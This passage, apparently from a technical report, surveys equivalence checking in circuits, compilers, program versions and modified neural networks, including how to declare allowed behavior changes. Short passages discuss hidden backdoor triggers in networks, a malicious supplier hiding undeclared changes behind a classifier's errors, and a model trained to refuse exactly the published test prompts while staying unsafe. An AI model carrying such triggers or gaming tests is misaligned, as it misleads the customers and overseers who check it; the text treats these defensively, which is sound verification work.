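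Finding an invariant is the hard part. Seufert and Scholl (2026) report in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* that a program can reconstruct it quickly if the designer only retimed the circuit. Further optimization can destroy the clues it needs, and the general problem is PSPACE-complete, which most theorists believe is harder than the combinational problem. Seufert and Scholl's program guesses relations from simulation, much as sweeping does, and uses a general proof algorithm to add any missing facts. It also outputs a certificate, so nobody has to trust the program itself.

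### What these proofs depend on

Circuit proofs need a finite set of Boolean inputs, so that a solver can settle every case given enough time. Designers can restrict the claim to a subset X of the inputs by adding a small circuit that outputs 1 for inputs in X and 0 for all others, and Kuehlmann and colleagues' checker accepts such restrictions. Neural networks run on digital hardware, so in principle one could write a network as a circuit, but it would consist largely of adders and multipliers, which SAT solvers handle worst.

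The proofs also need exact equality. If two signals are always equal, the checker can merge them because replacing one with the other doesn't change anything computed from them. If they are only within epsilon of each other, merging them can introduce a small error. These errors can add up over several merges, and later layers of a network can magnify them.

The last condition is that the two circuits share many inner signals. Zhu and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing how they prepared the miter. Grouping the gates of both circuits into larger blocks, in a way that kept corresponding parts recognizable, cut the running time by 62.5% on its own. With further changes aimed at XOR gates and the choice of blocks, Kissat's average time fell from 494 to 42 seconds, counting each unsolved miter as twice the time limit. The number of miters it solved rose only from 1,729 to 1,731.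 A quantized neural network has the same layers as its reference, so their units are easy to match. But rounding the weights slightly changes the values of almost all units, so a circuit checker finds hardly any exactly equal signals to merge.

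## How compilers are tested against each other and checked run by run

A compiler translates human-readable code into processor instructions, usually rewriting it along the way to make it faster. A mistake in the rewriting can cause a *miscompilation*, in which the compiled program runs but does something other than what its source code specifies. Proving a whole compiler correct is rarely practical. LLVM, for example, one of the two main open-source compilers for C, has about 2.6 million lines of code. Compiler writers have two easier ways to find miscompilations. They can run several compilers on the same program and compare the results, or prove that a compiler translated one particular program correctly.

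### Several compilers as each other's standard

A computer can easily generate a million random test programs, but someone then has to work out what each should print. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, avoided this work by compiling each program with several C compilers and running the results. If one compiled program prints something different from the others, its compiler may have a bug. McKeeman's group used this method, called *differential testing*, at the computer maker DIGITAL, where it exposed new bugs in C compilers every day.

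The method needs good test programs. A compiler rejects a string of random characters almost immediately, so the string tests very little of the compiler's code. McKeeman distinguished seven levels of test quality. The lowest is random characters, grammatically correct C is in between, and the highest is programs that compile, run, resemble real code and print the values of their variables. Tests at low levels also found bugs, such as a compiler that rejected the valid expression `1 == 1 == 1`.

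Some disagreements are false alarms. The C standard leaves certain choices to the compiler, such as the order in which a program evaluates the arguments of a function, so two compilers can give different results and both be right. Rounding also causes differences. McKeeman's group wasn't interested in those, so they printed only a few significant digits of each fractional number. This amounts to an informal version of epsilon-equivalence.

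A typical failing program had 500 to 600 lines, far more than a developer wants to read. McKeeman's system shortened it by trying 23 kinds of simplification, such as deleting a statement or replacing a constant with 1. After each change it reran the test, kept the change if the failure remained and undid it otherwise. It stopped when a full round of attempts changed nothing. This often took 10,000 or more compilations and left a program of a few lines.

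### Csmith

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, the best-known tool of this kind, which generates programs with exactly one correct result. This is difficult in C because the 1999 standard has 191 kinds of *undefined behavior*, such as signed integer overflow, after which the compiled program may do anything. In 52 other cases, the compiler may choose among several options. If a test program runs into any of these, a disagreement between compilers doesn't prove that one of them has a bug.

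Csmith builds a program from the top down by choosing randomly among the constructs that C's grammar allows, checking each new piece before keeping it. It rules out some hazards from the start, such as by giving every variable an initial value. For others, it tracks where each pointer may point and which variables each expression may read or change. If it generates `p + func()` and `func` may change `p`, the result could depend on which part runs first, so Csmith discards the call and tries something else. For arithmetic that could overflow, it uses small wrapper functions that check the numbers first.

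The finished program prints a checksum, a single number computed from the final values of its global variables. A script compiles the program with several compilers or optimization settings, runs each version and compares the checksums. With three or more compilers, a majority vote suggests which one is wrong. About 10% of the programs apparently never terminate, so the script stops them after a time limit.

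One of the bugs was in GCC, the other main open-source C compiler, as shipped with a release of Ubuntu Linux. When x was a signed character equal to 1 and y was an unsigned character equal to 255, the compiled code evaluated `x > y` as true.

Shrinking a failing program was harder than generating it. The programs that exposed the most crashes averaged 81 kilobytes, and the automatic shrinking tools of the time tended to introduce undefined behavior. For example, if a tool deletes the line that gives a variable its first value, compilers may still disagree on the shorter program, but the disagreement no longer indicates a bug. Yang and colleagues therefore relied on compiler warnings, run-time checks and much manual work.

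Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. Every compiler they tested crashed on at least one valid program and silently miscompiled another. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release until they are fixed. The researchers put the cost at under $1,000 per bug, including salaries.

Csmith found these bugs while barely increasing *coverage*, a measure of how much of a system's internal behavior a set of tests exercises. GCC's own test suite ran 75.13% of the compiler's lines, and adding 10,000 Csmith programs raised this to only 75.58%. Yang and colleagues suspect that line coverage is too shallow a measure. Csmith's programs combine language features in unusual ways, and a combination can fail even when existing tests have already run every line involved.

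### What testing found in a proved compiler

CompCert is a C compiler whose main stages have a machine-checked proof of correctness. Yang and colleagues tested it along with the others and found that it compiled `-1 <= (1 && x)`, which is always true, into code that evaluated it as false. This bug and five similar ones were in the unverified front end, which first reads and interprets the source code.

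Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor that the proof relied on. The description omitted a limit on the size of a number inside one instruction, so CompCert produced instructions whose numbers were too large. The assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine code, caught the error. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but the real processor differed from that description, just as a deployed neural network that rounds its numbers differs from its theoretical version.

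CompCert had none of the optimization bugs that Csmith found in every other compiler it tested. By early 2011, Csmith had found no miscompilations in CompCert's development version after about six years of processor time.

### Changing code that never runs

Differential testing normally needs a second compiler, or at least a second setting of the same one. Le, Afshari and Su, in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (2014), vary the test program instead. Two programs P and Q are *equivalent modulo inputs* for a set of inputs I if

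P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I

Orion tests compilers using variants of a program P that must produce exactly the same outputs as P on a chosen set of inputs I, but may behave differently on any other input. Such variants are easy to produce because they only have to match P on I. Orion compiles P without optimization, runs it on the inputs in I, and records the outputs and which statements ran. It then deletes some of the statements that never ran, compiles the result at several optimization levels, and runs it on I again. If any output has changed, the compiler has a bug. If P has no undefined behavior on these inputs, neither do the variants, since they run the same statements.

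Deleting code that a program doesn't run still tests the compiler, because the compiler doesn't know which inputs the program will receive. It has to analyze and optimize all of the code, so the deletions affect how it optimizes the rest. One program from GCC's test suite passes small records of three bytes each to a function that checks their contents and aborts if any are wrong. The contents are right, so the abort statements never run. When Orion deleted some of them, the function became short enough for LLVM's C compiler, Clang, to copy its body into the main program. There, one optimization combined the writes to a three-byte record into a single four-byte operation. Another optimization then treated this operation as undefined because it went past the end of the record, and failed to produce the instructions that fill the record in. Clang had compiled the original program correctly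 because the function was too long to copy.

In eleven months, Le and colleagues found 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, and 95 of them were miscompilations. Most came from variants of Csmith programs that had not triggered any bug in their original form. The team also tested CompCert and found a few problems in its front end but none in its verified parts. The project's page at UC Davis now lists 1,602 bugs in GCC and LLVM.

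Differential testing still finds bugs, particularly in compilers for newer languages. *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) reports 25 miscompilation bugs in the most popular compiler for programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Eight were in production code and received a severity rating.

### Proving one compilation at a time

All of these methods run programs on particular inputs, so they can miss a miscompilation that shows up only on other inputs. *Translation validation* covers all inputs of a given program. After each compilation, it tries to prove that the output is a correct translation of the source program, without proving the compiler correct.

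*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool of the same name that checks LLVM run by run. LLVM translates source code into an intermediate language, then rewrites the result in many steps. Alive2 takes a function before and after such a step and turns both versions into logical formulas. It passes these to an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver to formulas about values such as integers and fractional numbers.

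Requiring the two versions to be equivalent would be too strict, because compilers are allowed to change what a program does where the language leaves its behavior open. Alive2 checks *refinement* instead. If B(x) is the set of behaviors that the original function may show on input x, and B′(x) is the corresponding set for the optimized version, then refinement requires

B′(x) ⊆ B(x) for every x

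The optimized version may resolve a choice that the original left open, but it must not do anything the original could not have done. When neither version leaves any choice open, refinement means that the two must behave identically.

Lopes and Regehr give a small example in *Alive2 Part 1*. The original function returns x / y. The new one returns 8888 if y is zero and x / y otherwise. Division by zero is undefined in LLVM's intermediate language, so when y = 0 the original may do anything, including return 8888. For any other y, the two functions do the same thing. The new function therefore refines the original. If a compiler instead replaced the second function with the first, Alive2 would reject the change and give y = 0 as a counterexample, because a function that always returned 8888 for that input could now do anything.

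To find a counterexample, the solver must find an input on which the optimized function can behave in a way that the original cannot under any of its permitted choices. The condition is simpler for the miter that circuit designers use, where the solver only has to find an input that makes two outputs differ.

One bug that Alive2 found was in how LLVM reordered additions. The original code adds four 8-bit numbers as ((a + b) + c) + d, and LLVM changed this to (a + c) + (b + d) so that the processor could do two additions at once. Signed 8-bit numbers range from −128 to 127. With a = c = 100 and b = d = −100, the running totals in the original are 0, 100 and 0, but in the new version a + c is 200, which is out of range. The additions were flagged as never overflowing, so the result became undefined. LLVM's developers fixed the bug by removing the flag from the new code. The order of addition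 also matters in neural networks, where it changes how sums of fractional numbers are rounded.

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own unit tests and reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which had been fixed by the time they published. LLVM passed these tests, but many of them only look for a certain instruction in the optimized code, whereas Alive2 checks what the code does on all inputs. The work also exposed gaps in LLVM's written specification. The description of one instruction could be read in at least five ways, and different parts of the compiler relied on different readings, so some programs were compiled incorrectly.

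On larger programs, Alive2 often fails to determine whether the compiler's changes are correct. While LLVM compiled the database SQLite, it changed functions about 12,200 times. Alive2 proved 2,314 of these changes correct and rejected 38. It ran out of time on another 2,102 and out of memory on 100, and 7,543 involved features that it did not support.

A successful check is not always a full proof, because Alive2 examines loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions. Lopes and colleagues tried it on 36 bugs reported by others, and it missed seven. One of these needed a loop to run about 65,000 times. It missed five others because it used a simplified model of how function calls affect memory. During the project, Lopes and colleagues also found six bugs in the solver that could make it give wrong answers.

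### Keeping inputs that produce new combinations

*Fuzzing* means running a program on large numbers of random or randomly altered inputs. Many fuzzers are guided by coverage, which is the code that the inputs have reached so far. They keep any input that reaches new code, alter it further, and discard the rest.

This works well for finding crashes in one program, but it can throw away inputs that would lead to a disagreement between two. Petsios, Tang and colleagues, in *NEZHA* (2017), show this with two functions that check a file's version number. Function A rejects odd numbers first and then anything outside the range 1 to 7. Function B first rejects anything outside 3 to 7 and then odd numbers. They disagree only about version 2, which A accepts and B rejects. Suppose the fuzzer tries 7, 0 and 1, in that order:

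| Input | What A does | What B does | New code reached? | New combination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | rejects as odd | finds it in range, rejects as odd | yes | yes |
| 0 | finds it even, rejects as out of range | rejects as out of range | yes | yes |
| 1 | rejects as odd | rejects as out of range | no | yes |

An ordinary fuzzer discards the 1 because both functions have already taken these branches on other inputs, but NEZHA keeps it because the functions have not taken this *pair* of branches on the same input before. Adding 1 to it then gives 2, the input on which A and B disagree. The ordinary fuzzer could still reach 2 by changing 7 or 0 in some other way, so NEZHA's advantage is that it finds disagreements faster. When NEZHA has no access to a program's code, it can look for new combinations of outputs, such as pairs of error codes.

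Petsios and colleagues tested NEZHA mainly on six software libraries that check the certificates websites use to prove their identity. It found six times as many distinct disagreements per input as the general-purpose fuzzer AFL, which generated its inputs from one library at a time. It found disagreements at 52 times the rate of Frankencerts and 27 times the rate of Mucerts, both made specifically for certificates.

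NEZHA found 778 disagreements across all the software tested, 764 of them in the certificate libraries. Each disagreement is a different combination of error codes in which at least one program accepted a file and another rejected it, and a single fault can appear in many combinations. No two of the libraries had more than 33 distinct disagreements with each other. But some of the faults were serious, including two that allowed malicious files to get past the virus scanner ClamAV.

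### Shared errors, and which side is wrong

Differential testing cannot reveal an error that all the compared programs share. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They say this is because most bugs are in code that works on a compiler's internal representation of the program, and these representations vary a great deal between compilers. However, separately written programs do not always fail independently. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, and a substantial number of the errors were correlated.

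A modified neural network is derived from its reference and will have inherited most of its errors, so comparing the two is a poor way to find out whether either is right. The comparison can still show whether the modified network behaves as the reference does, because an inherited error is not an undeclared change. Either network may also contain a hidden *trigger*, a rare input pattern that switches on behavior otherwise absent. A comparison will not reveal a trigger that the reference already had and the modified network preserves.

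A disagreement also doesn't show which side is wrong. Most of the bugs McKeeman's group found were in the comparison compilers, not in DIGITAL's own. Compiler testers can take a majority vote or consult the C standard, but someone with two neural networks and no specification can do neither.

When a copy is tested against a trusted reference, any disagreement is by convention treated as a fault in the copy. McKeeman recommends the same rule to companies that replace an old compiler with a new one. Their customers' programs may depend on the old compiler's behavior, so the test should flag every changed result, even where the old compiler was wrong and the new one is right. Under this rule, a supplier who corrects a mistake in a neural network has to declare the correction like any other change.

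## How to write down the changes that are allowed

A declaration has to settle two things for any input someone might try: whether the modified copy may differ from the reference there, and what it may do instead. It therefore needs a *declared region* D, the set of inputs on which behavior is supposed to change, and a specification S, which gives the set S(x) of acceptable outputs for each input x in D. With f for the reference, g for the copy and X for the inputs under comparison, the copy passes if

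g(x) ≈ f(x) for every x in X outside D

g(x) ∈ S(x) for every x in X inside D

where ≈ stands for the chosen equivalence relation. An input that breaks either condition is a counterexample. If D is empty, only the first condition matters and the check is an ordinary equivalence check.

Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the reference outputs yes above 0.5 and no otherwise. The supplier declares that the modified copy will output no for inputs from 0.6 to 0.7. A copy that outputs no from 0.6 to 0.72 makes the declared change but fails at 0.71, where it should still match the reference's yes. A copy that outputs no only from 0.6 to 0.68 fails at 0.69, because part of the declared change is missing. The first copy would pass if it were tested only on inputs from 0.6 to 0.7, and the second would pass if it were tested only on inputs outside that range.

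A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so its numerical output cannot jump at the border of D. If the reference outputs 0.9 in and around D, and the declaration requires at most 0.1 inside D and agreement to within 0.05 outside it, no ReLU network can meet both requirements. The declaration therefore needs a narrow buffer on each side of D, say from 0.59 to 0.6 and from 0.7 to 0.71, where any value between the old output and the new one is acceptable. Top-1 equivalence avoids most of this problem because the top-scoring output can change at a single point while the scores change gradually.

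### Patching a finished chip

Chip designers have handled declared changes for decades through engineering change orders. Late in a project, a chip's layout reflects months of optimization, so engineers who find a bug patch the existing circuit instead of generating a new one. *Engineering Change Order for Combinational and Sequential Design Rectification* (Jiang, Kravets and Lee, 2020) defines the task with two circuits, the current one and one that implements the updated specification. The patch should change the current circuit as little as possible while making it equivalent to the updated one, which a miter can then confirm. D is the set of inputs on which the old and updated specifications differ, and S(x) is the updated output, so nobody has to write down D separately.

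*Learning to Automate the Design Updates From Observed Engineering Changes* (Kravets, Jiang and Riener) gives a real example in which `a and not b` is replaced with `a and not b and d`. The two expressions differ only when a = 1, b = 0 and d = 0, where the new value is 0, so D covers one of the eight combinations of these three signals. But the chip contains 48 copies of the block that includes this expression, and each copy affects 40 outputs. After aggressive optimization, this small change to the specification can require a patch with over a hundred inputs and outputs.

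Change orders have also become more common and larger. According to Li and Stratman's *The Future of Functional ECO Automation and Logical Equivalence Checking* (2025), a typical chip project in 2010 had one or two change orders of up to 20 gates each, while a project in 2023 had between 10 and more than 100, some with over 1,000 gates. Li and Stratman work for Cadence, which sells tools for handling change orders.

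When no circuit exists for the updated specification, engineers can compare the patched design with the old one and inspect the differences. Siemens' *The Many Flavors of Equivalence Checking* describes this as a way to verify that a fix makes the desired correction "and nothing more". The comparison takes from a few hours to about a day, whereas rerunning all simulations can take a week. Customers usually still rerun the simulations afterwards.

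Intel's engineers instead build the exception into the proof. *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence* (KiranKumar, Gupta and Bindumadhava, 2014) reports that when they add an instruction to a graphics processor, the checker excludes that instruction from the inputs and compares the new design with the old one on everything else. They take the same approach with "chicken bits", switches that let software disable a risky feature after the chip has been made. With the feature off, the new design must match the old one. These switches define D exactly, but adding one often disturbs the chip's normal functions by accident, so they need checking too.

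Allowing exceptions makes proofs much harder. Circuit checkers save most of their effort by merging equal internal signals, but two designs whose outputs may differ under some conditions also differ internally. *Scalable Conditional Equivalence Checking* (Baumgartner, Mony and colleagues, 2009) reports that these differences rule out a merging technique that can make checks of circuits with memory 100,000 times faster. The group's program at IBM looks for weaker facts, such as "whenever the data is valid, these two signals are equal". For a floating-point unit whose comparison involved 120,000 gates, it proved 11,000 of 254,000 candidate facts in four hours. The group had no other way to solve the problem without simplifying the design by hand.

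### Comparing two versions of a program

Software developers routinely run old tests on each new version of a program to check that nothing has broken. *Regression verification* replaces those tests with a proof that the two versions behave alike. Godlin and Strichman argue in *Regression verification* that this is easier in practice than proving a single program correct. Nobody has to specify what the program should do, and the problem splits naturally into comparisons of matching functions. Proofs about loops and recursive functions normally require someone to find an invariant, but here an obvious candidate is that matching calls with equal inputs return equal results.

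The same idea lets a checker skip code that hasn't changed. *Regression Verification*, an earlier proposal by Strichman and Godlin, replaces an unchanged function in both versions with a placeholder. The solver assumes only that the placeholder returns equal outputs for equal inputs, so it doesn't need to analyze the function's contents. The aim is to make the work needed for the proof depend on the size of the change rather than the size of the program.

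When the checker finds a difference, a developer must decide whether it is a bug or an intended change. One edit can produce exponentially many counterexamples, so approving them one by one is impractical. Strichman and Godlin therefore planned to let developers describe the allowed changes in a formula.

Kawaguchi, Lahiri and Rebelo (2010), in *Conditional equivalence*, provide a framework for this. They point out that most bug fixes and new features change behavior, so a tool that checks full equivalence is of little help with them. *Conditional equivalence* requires two versions to agree only on a subset of inputs. Hawblitzel, Kawaguchi and colleagues, in *Mutual Summaries*, give the example of a program that evaluates arithmetic expressions. The new version takes an extra setting, isU, which switches it to unsigned arithmetic. The requirement is

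(x₁ = x₂ and not isU) ⇒ result₁ = result₂

Here D is the set of inputs with isU switched on, and the formula does not restrict the results for those inputs. Kawaguchi and colleagues also describe the reverse procedure, which takes two versions and computes conditions under which they agree. A customer could compare such a condition with the supplier's declaration.

*Relational equivalence* replaces equality with some other stated relation between the two outputs. If a program used to report prices in dollars and now reports them in cents, the new result should be exactly 100 times the old one. In the general formula, this means that S(x) can depend on f(x). Felsing, Grebing and colleagues (2014), in *Automating Regression Verification*, built a tool that supports both conditional and relational equivalence. It searches automatically for a formula that connects the two programs while they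 run. One of their examples adds up the numbers from 1 to n in two ways. The first version, g₁(n), adds each number after the recursive call returns, and the second, g₂(n, s), passes a running total s along. The connecting formula is

g₁(n) + s = g₂(n, s)

With s = 0, it gives the desired equality, and the solver never has to work out the sum. Using the better of two solvers, the tool proved equivalence for 20 of 23 equivalent pairs of small programs, compared with eight for Godlin and Strichman's tool. It also found a counterexample for all nine non-equivalent pairs. Each pair had at most 53 lines of code in total, and the tool handled only whole numbers.

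Proofs about larger programs often run out of time, and an interrupted proof normally guarantees nothing. *Partition-Based Regression Verification* (Böhme, Oliveira and Roychoudhury, 2013) avoids this by checking the inputs in groups. Its program runs one input on both versions and records which branches of the code mattered. From these it derives a condition that covers all inputs on which the two versions agree, or disagree, for the same reason as on that input. It then negates part of the condition to get an input outside the group, and repeats. If it runs out of time, its results for the completed groups remain valid.

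In their example, the old program returns i if i is positive and 0 otherwise. A programmer wants it to return i + 1 for positive i and makes the program add 1 to i at the start:

| Input i | Old output | New output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 0 | 0 | unchanged, as required |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | undeclared change |
| above 0 | i | i + 1 | declared change |

The inputs −1 and 1 together exercise every path through both programs, but neither reveals the mistake at 0. The partition method finds the mistake because the two versions take different branches at 0, so 0 forms its own group.

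Böhme and colleagues also tested the method on the history of Apache CLI, a library that interprets command-line options. In one revision, a developer fixing one bug introduced another. Users took two months to report the new bug, and the fix took a year. The partition method took 88 seconds to produce an input that exposed it.

### Repairing a network

Neural networks have no branches in their code, but each ReLU unit is either active or inactive for a given input. All inputs with the same pattern of active units form a *linear region*, within which the network computes a linear function. Methods for repairing networks use these regions.

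*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) computes the smallest change to one layer's weights that corrects a network's mistakes on a given set of inputs. This is difficult because changing a weight affects both the values the network computes and the borders of its linear regions. The paper separates the two effects by using two copies of the network. The first keeps its original weights and only determines which units are active. The second computes the output with those same units active, and only its weights change. The output for any fixed input then depends linearly on the changes to a layer, so finding the smallest repair is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

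In their small example, a network N outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The repaired network N′ should output between −1 and −0.8 for the first input and between −0.2 and 0 for the second. If Δ₂, Δ₃ and Δ₄ are changes to three numbers in the first layer, then

N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

The first requirement means Δ₂ must be at least 0.6. Choosing Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ ≈ 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0 gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2, and no other solution has a smaller sum of absolute changes. For ReLU networks, the method also handles certain infinite sets of inputs, such as all the images on a line between a clear handwritten digit and a foggy one. It only has to correct the points where the line starts, ends or crosses from one of the network's linear regions to the next.

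This proves the second condition of the general formula but not the first. Sotoudeh and Thakur guarantee that the repaired inputs get the right outputs, but they only measure the loss of accuracy on other inputs. They repaired an image classifier on 752 photographs, only 18.6% of which it had classified correctly. Repairing the best layer lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the same 752 photographs lowered it by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings. These are net losses, so the share of ordinary photographs with a changed answer may have been higher.

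Changing only a few weights can still have large effects on a network's behavior. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) defines repair as changing at most k parameters so that the network meets a specification on a given set of inputs, and explains that the patch must be small enough that the rest of the safety case still holds. Limiting the number of parameters doesn't guarantee this, because changing even one weight can affect the network's output everywhere (Fu and Li, 2021, *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*).

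Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network to the output. The patch has full effect in the faulty linear region and fades to zero just outside it, so farther away the repaired network provably gives the original outputs. The parameter γ controls how steeply the patch fades. The narrow strip where it fades is needed to keep the network continuous, and it serves the same purpose as the buffer around D.

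Fu and Li's example is a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, whose output should lie between 0 and 2, but it returns 2.6 for the input (0.9, 0.9). In the faulty region the network computes 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the patch adds −½x₁ − ½x₂, which lowers that output to 1.7. The patch also changes outputs in that region that were already between 0 and 2. For (0.5, 0.3), it lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.4. Both values meet the specification, so the repair counts as correct. A customer who wants to keep the 0.8 has to draw D around only the inputs whose output exceeds 2, and leave room for a buffer.

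### Locality tests in editing and unlearning

Developers check most changes to language models by testing a sample of inputs, without any proof. *Model editing* changes a specific fact in a model, such as who runs a certain company. Developers typically test the edited question, some rephrasings of it, and other questions whose answers should stay the same. This last group tests the edit's *locality*. It is a sample from outside D, and its usefulness depends on which questions it contains. In the one-dimensional example, the faulty copy fails at 0.71 but behaves perfectly at 0.2. Questions close to the edit, such as who runs a rival company or what jobs the same person held earlier, are therefore more likely to reveal a problem than questions about geometry.

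*Unlearning* means trying to remove the influence of certain training data, for instance because a person has demanded its deletion. *PRUNE* (2025) treats this as a repair problem, and formally defines repair as correcting the outputs on a chosen set while keeping good performance on the remaining data. Good performance is a weaker requirement than agreement with the reference. Unlearning also complicates the choice of reference, because the ideal is often the model that training without the deleted data would have produced, and that model might differ slightly from the original on any input.

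The side effects of such changes are common enough to discourage companies from making them. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews in which practitioners said they avoided published repair methods partly because they feared damage to other properties of their models. The researchers collected 36 methods and tested the 16 recent ones they could reproduce. Six of these retrain or fine-tune the whole model, two work on particular layers, and eight adjust the weights of particular units. The 16 include REASSURE and editable training, which trains a model from the start so that later edits do less damage.

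The team tested all methods under the same conditions. Besides accuracy, they measured fairness, robustness to small disturbances, and *backward compatibility*, for which they used the probability that an answer that was right before the repair is wrong after it:

P( g(x) ≠ y | f(x) = y )

where y is the correct answer. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a repair corrects 60 answers and breaks 30. Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but 30 of the 900 correct answers, or 3.3%, are now wrong.

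None of the 16 methods combined the best repair performance with improved accuracy and no harm to the other three properties. Methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole model corrected the most errors, and all types of method became less effective as models grew. The problem may be worse than the study reports for someone who relies on the old model's behavior, because the study's compatibility measure doesn't count cases where one wrong answer replaces another.

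### When the region is a topic

D can be a list of signal values for a chip, but for a language model it is usually a topic, and topics have no exact borders. Multiverse Computing's version of DeepSeek R1 is supposed to answer political questions that the original evaded. A question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 clearly belongs in D. It is less clear whether D includes a question about hotels near the square or a request to translate a news report about a protest. A conversation can also begin as travel advice and turn to politics in its tenth message, so the definition of D has to specify whether it covers the whole conversation or only the part from that message on.

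In practice, testers would have a *classifier*, a second model, decide which inputs are in D, and its errors matter more than one might expect. Suppose that 2% of a customer's traffic is in D, and that the classifier wrongly assigns 5% of all other traffic to D as well. Then

0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049

so 4.9% of all traffic is wrongly excused from the comparison with the reference, which is more than twice the size of D itself. If the classifier also recognizes 90% of the inputs that really are in D, it excuses 6.7% of traffic in total, and nearly three quarters of that should have been compared. The remaining 10% of D, or 0.2% of traffic, causes false alarms wherever the copy makes the promised change. To bring the wrongly excused share down to 0.1% of traffic, the classifier's false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%.

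This calculation assumes an honest supplier. A malicious supplier who knows the classifier can look for harmless-looking texts that it wrongly assigns to D and hide an undeclared change in how the model responds to them. The overall error rate then hardly matters, because the supplier needs only one type of text that the classifier reliably misclassifies.

The parties could define D as the inputs that a particular version of the classifier assigns to it. That removes any dispute about the border, but D then includes the 4.9% of traffic that has nothing to do with politics. A better remedy is to make S stricter, so that inputs in D are still meaningfully tested. For the modified R1, S could require the copy to give the same answer as the original, unless the original evaded the question, in which case the copy must answer it. If the classifier wrongly assigns the hotel question to D, the copy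 still has to recommend what the original did. Someone must still judge what counts as an evasion and when two answers are the same.

Suppliers could also use a switch, as the chip designers do, and deliver a behavior edit as a separate set of weights that the customer can turn off. The model should match the reference exactly when the edit is off. The copy is just as hard to check when the edit is on, but the customer can limit the edit to the applications that need it.

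### Declarations that are too vague to fail

Some declarations allow so much that no copy could violate them. If a supplier announces "improved answers and various fixes", D could be every input and S(x) every output, much as with undefined behavior in C. Here are three vague declarations, with versions that a copy could fail:

| Vague declaration | Testable version |
|---|---|
| The model is more helpful. | On 400 listed prompts that the reference refuses, the copy gives an answer. On all other prompts in the test set, its greedy output is the same as the reference's. |
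| Small differences may occur. | At every position in a stated set of texts, the total variation from the reference is below 0.05. |
| Safety behavior is unchanged. | The copy refuses every prompt on a published list that the reference refuses. |

The testable versions cover much less than the vague ones appear to. A copy could refuse every prompt on a list and still be unsafe, for example because the supplier trained it to refuse exactly those prompts. The customer can reduce this risk by keeping some of the test prompts secret and agreeing with the supplier only on how to choose them.

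In ordinary regression testing, as Strichman and Godlin describe it, a developer who decides that a changed result is legitimate updates the stored answer. This is reasonable when the developer and the customer are the same person. But if a supplier can extend the declaration after seeing the counterexamples, it can turn every failure into a declared change. The supplier should therefore fix D and S before the comparison starts, and any later extension should count as a new declaration that the customer may reject.

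A customer can test the declaration before testing the copy. Applying the definition of D to a month of ordinary traffic shows how much of that traffic falls inside D, where the copy is allowed to differ from the reference. To test S, the customer can replace the reference's answers inside D with plainly unacceptable ones, such as answers to different questions. If the altered reference passes, S is too loose.

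## When the weights stay the same and the software or hardware changes

A new serving library, a faster GPU routine or a different chip should not change a model's behavior. The declared region is therefore empty, so an ordinary equivalence check is enough, and the problem closely resembles compiler testing.

A developer usually writes a model in Python, and a framework such as PyTorch can turn this code into a graph. The graph's nodes are operations, such as matrix multiplication, and its edges carry *tensors*, which are arrays of numbers. If the model is too big for one processor, another program splits the graph across many. Each operation then runs as one or more *kernels*, small programs that thousands of GPU threads execute at once. Compilers translate kernels for NVIDIA's GPUs into PTX, the lowest-level instruction set that the company documents publicly, and other software adapts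 the PTX to the particular chip. Checkers exist for graphs and for PTX, but their proofs don't cover the adaptation to the chip.

### Graphs split across many processors

Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, compare the plan for training a model on thousands of GPUs with the same model written for a single processor. Suppose a layer has to compute

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

One GPU may compute the first two terms and another GPU the last two. An operation called all-reduce then adds the partial sums and gives both GPUs the total. If the plan leaves out the all-reduce, each GPU continues with only its own partial sum. The program doesn't crash, so the engineers may not notice the error for weeks.

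TrainVerify uses a record of how each original tensor relates to its pieces, which may be identical copies, parts to join end to end, or partial sums to add up. It replaces the numbers with symbols and uses an SMT solver to try to prove that the pieces always reassemble into the original tensor. A whole language model is far too large to check this way at once, so TrainVerify divides the original and split computation graphs into matching stages and checks each pair separately.

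It also shrinks the tensors. Every entry of a matrix product follows the same formula, so a proof for a small matrix also holds for a large one. Each sum must still have at least two terms, because otherwise there would be no addition to check. Lu and colleagues prove that this shortcut is valid for operations that repeat one formula in a regular pattern.

| Model | Parameters | GPUs in the plan | Hours to verify |
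|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 512 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 | 405 billion | 8,192 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 billion | 128 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 2,048 | 9.0 |

Lu and colleagues recreated 14 real bugs from three training systems, and TrainVerify detected every one within a minute on a small plan. It also found new errors in nnScaler, the training framework they built it on. In one, the plan split a text into pieces but didn't split the table of word positions to match, so the model would have treated every piece as the beginning of a text.

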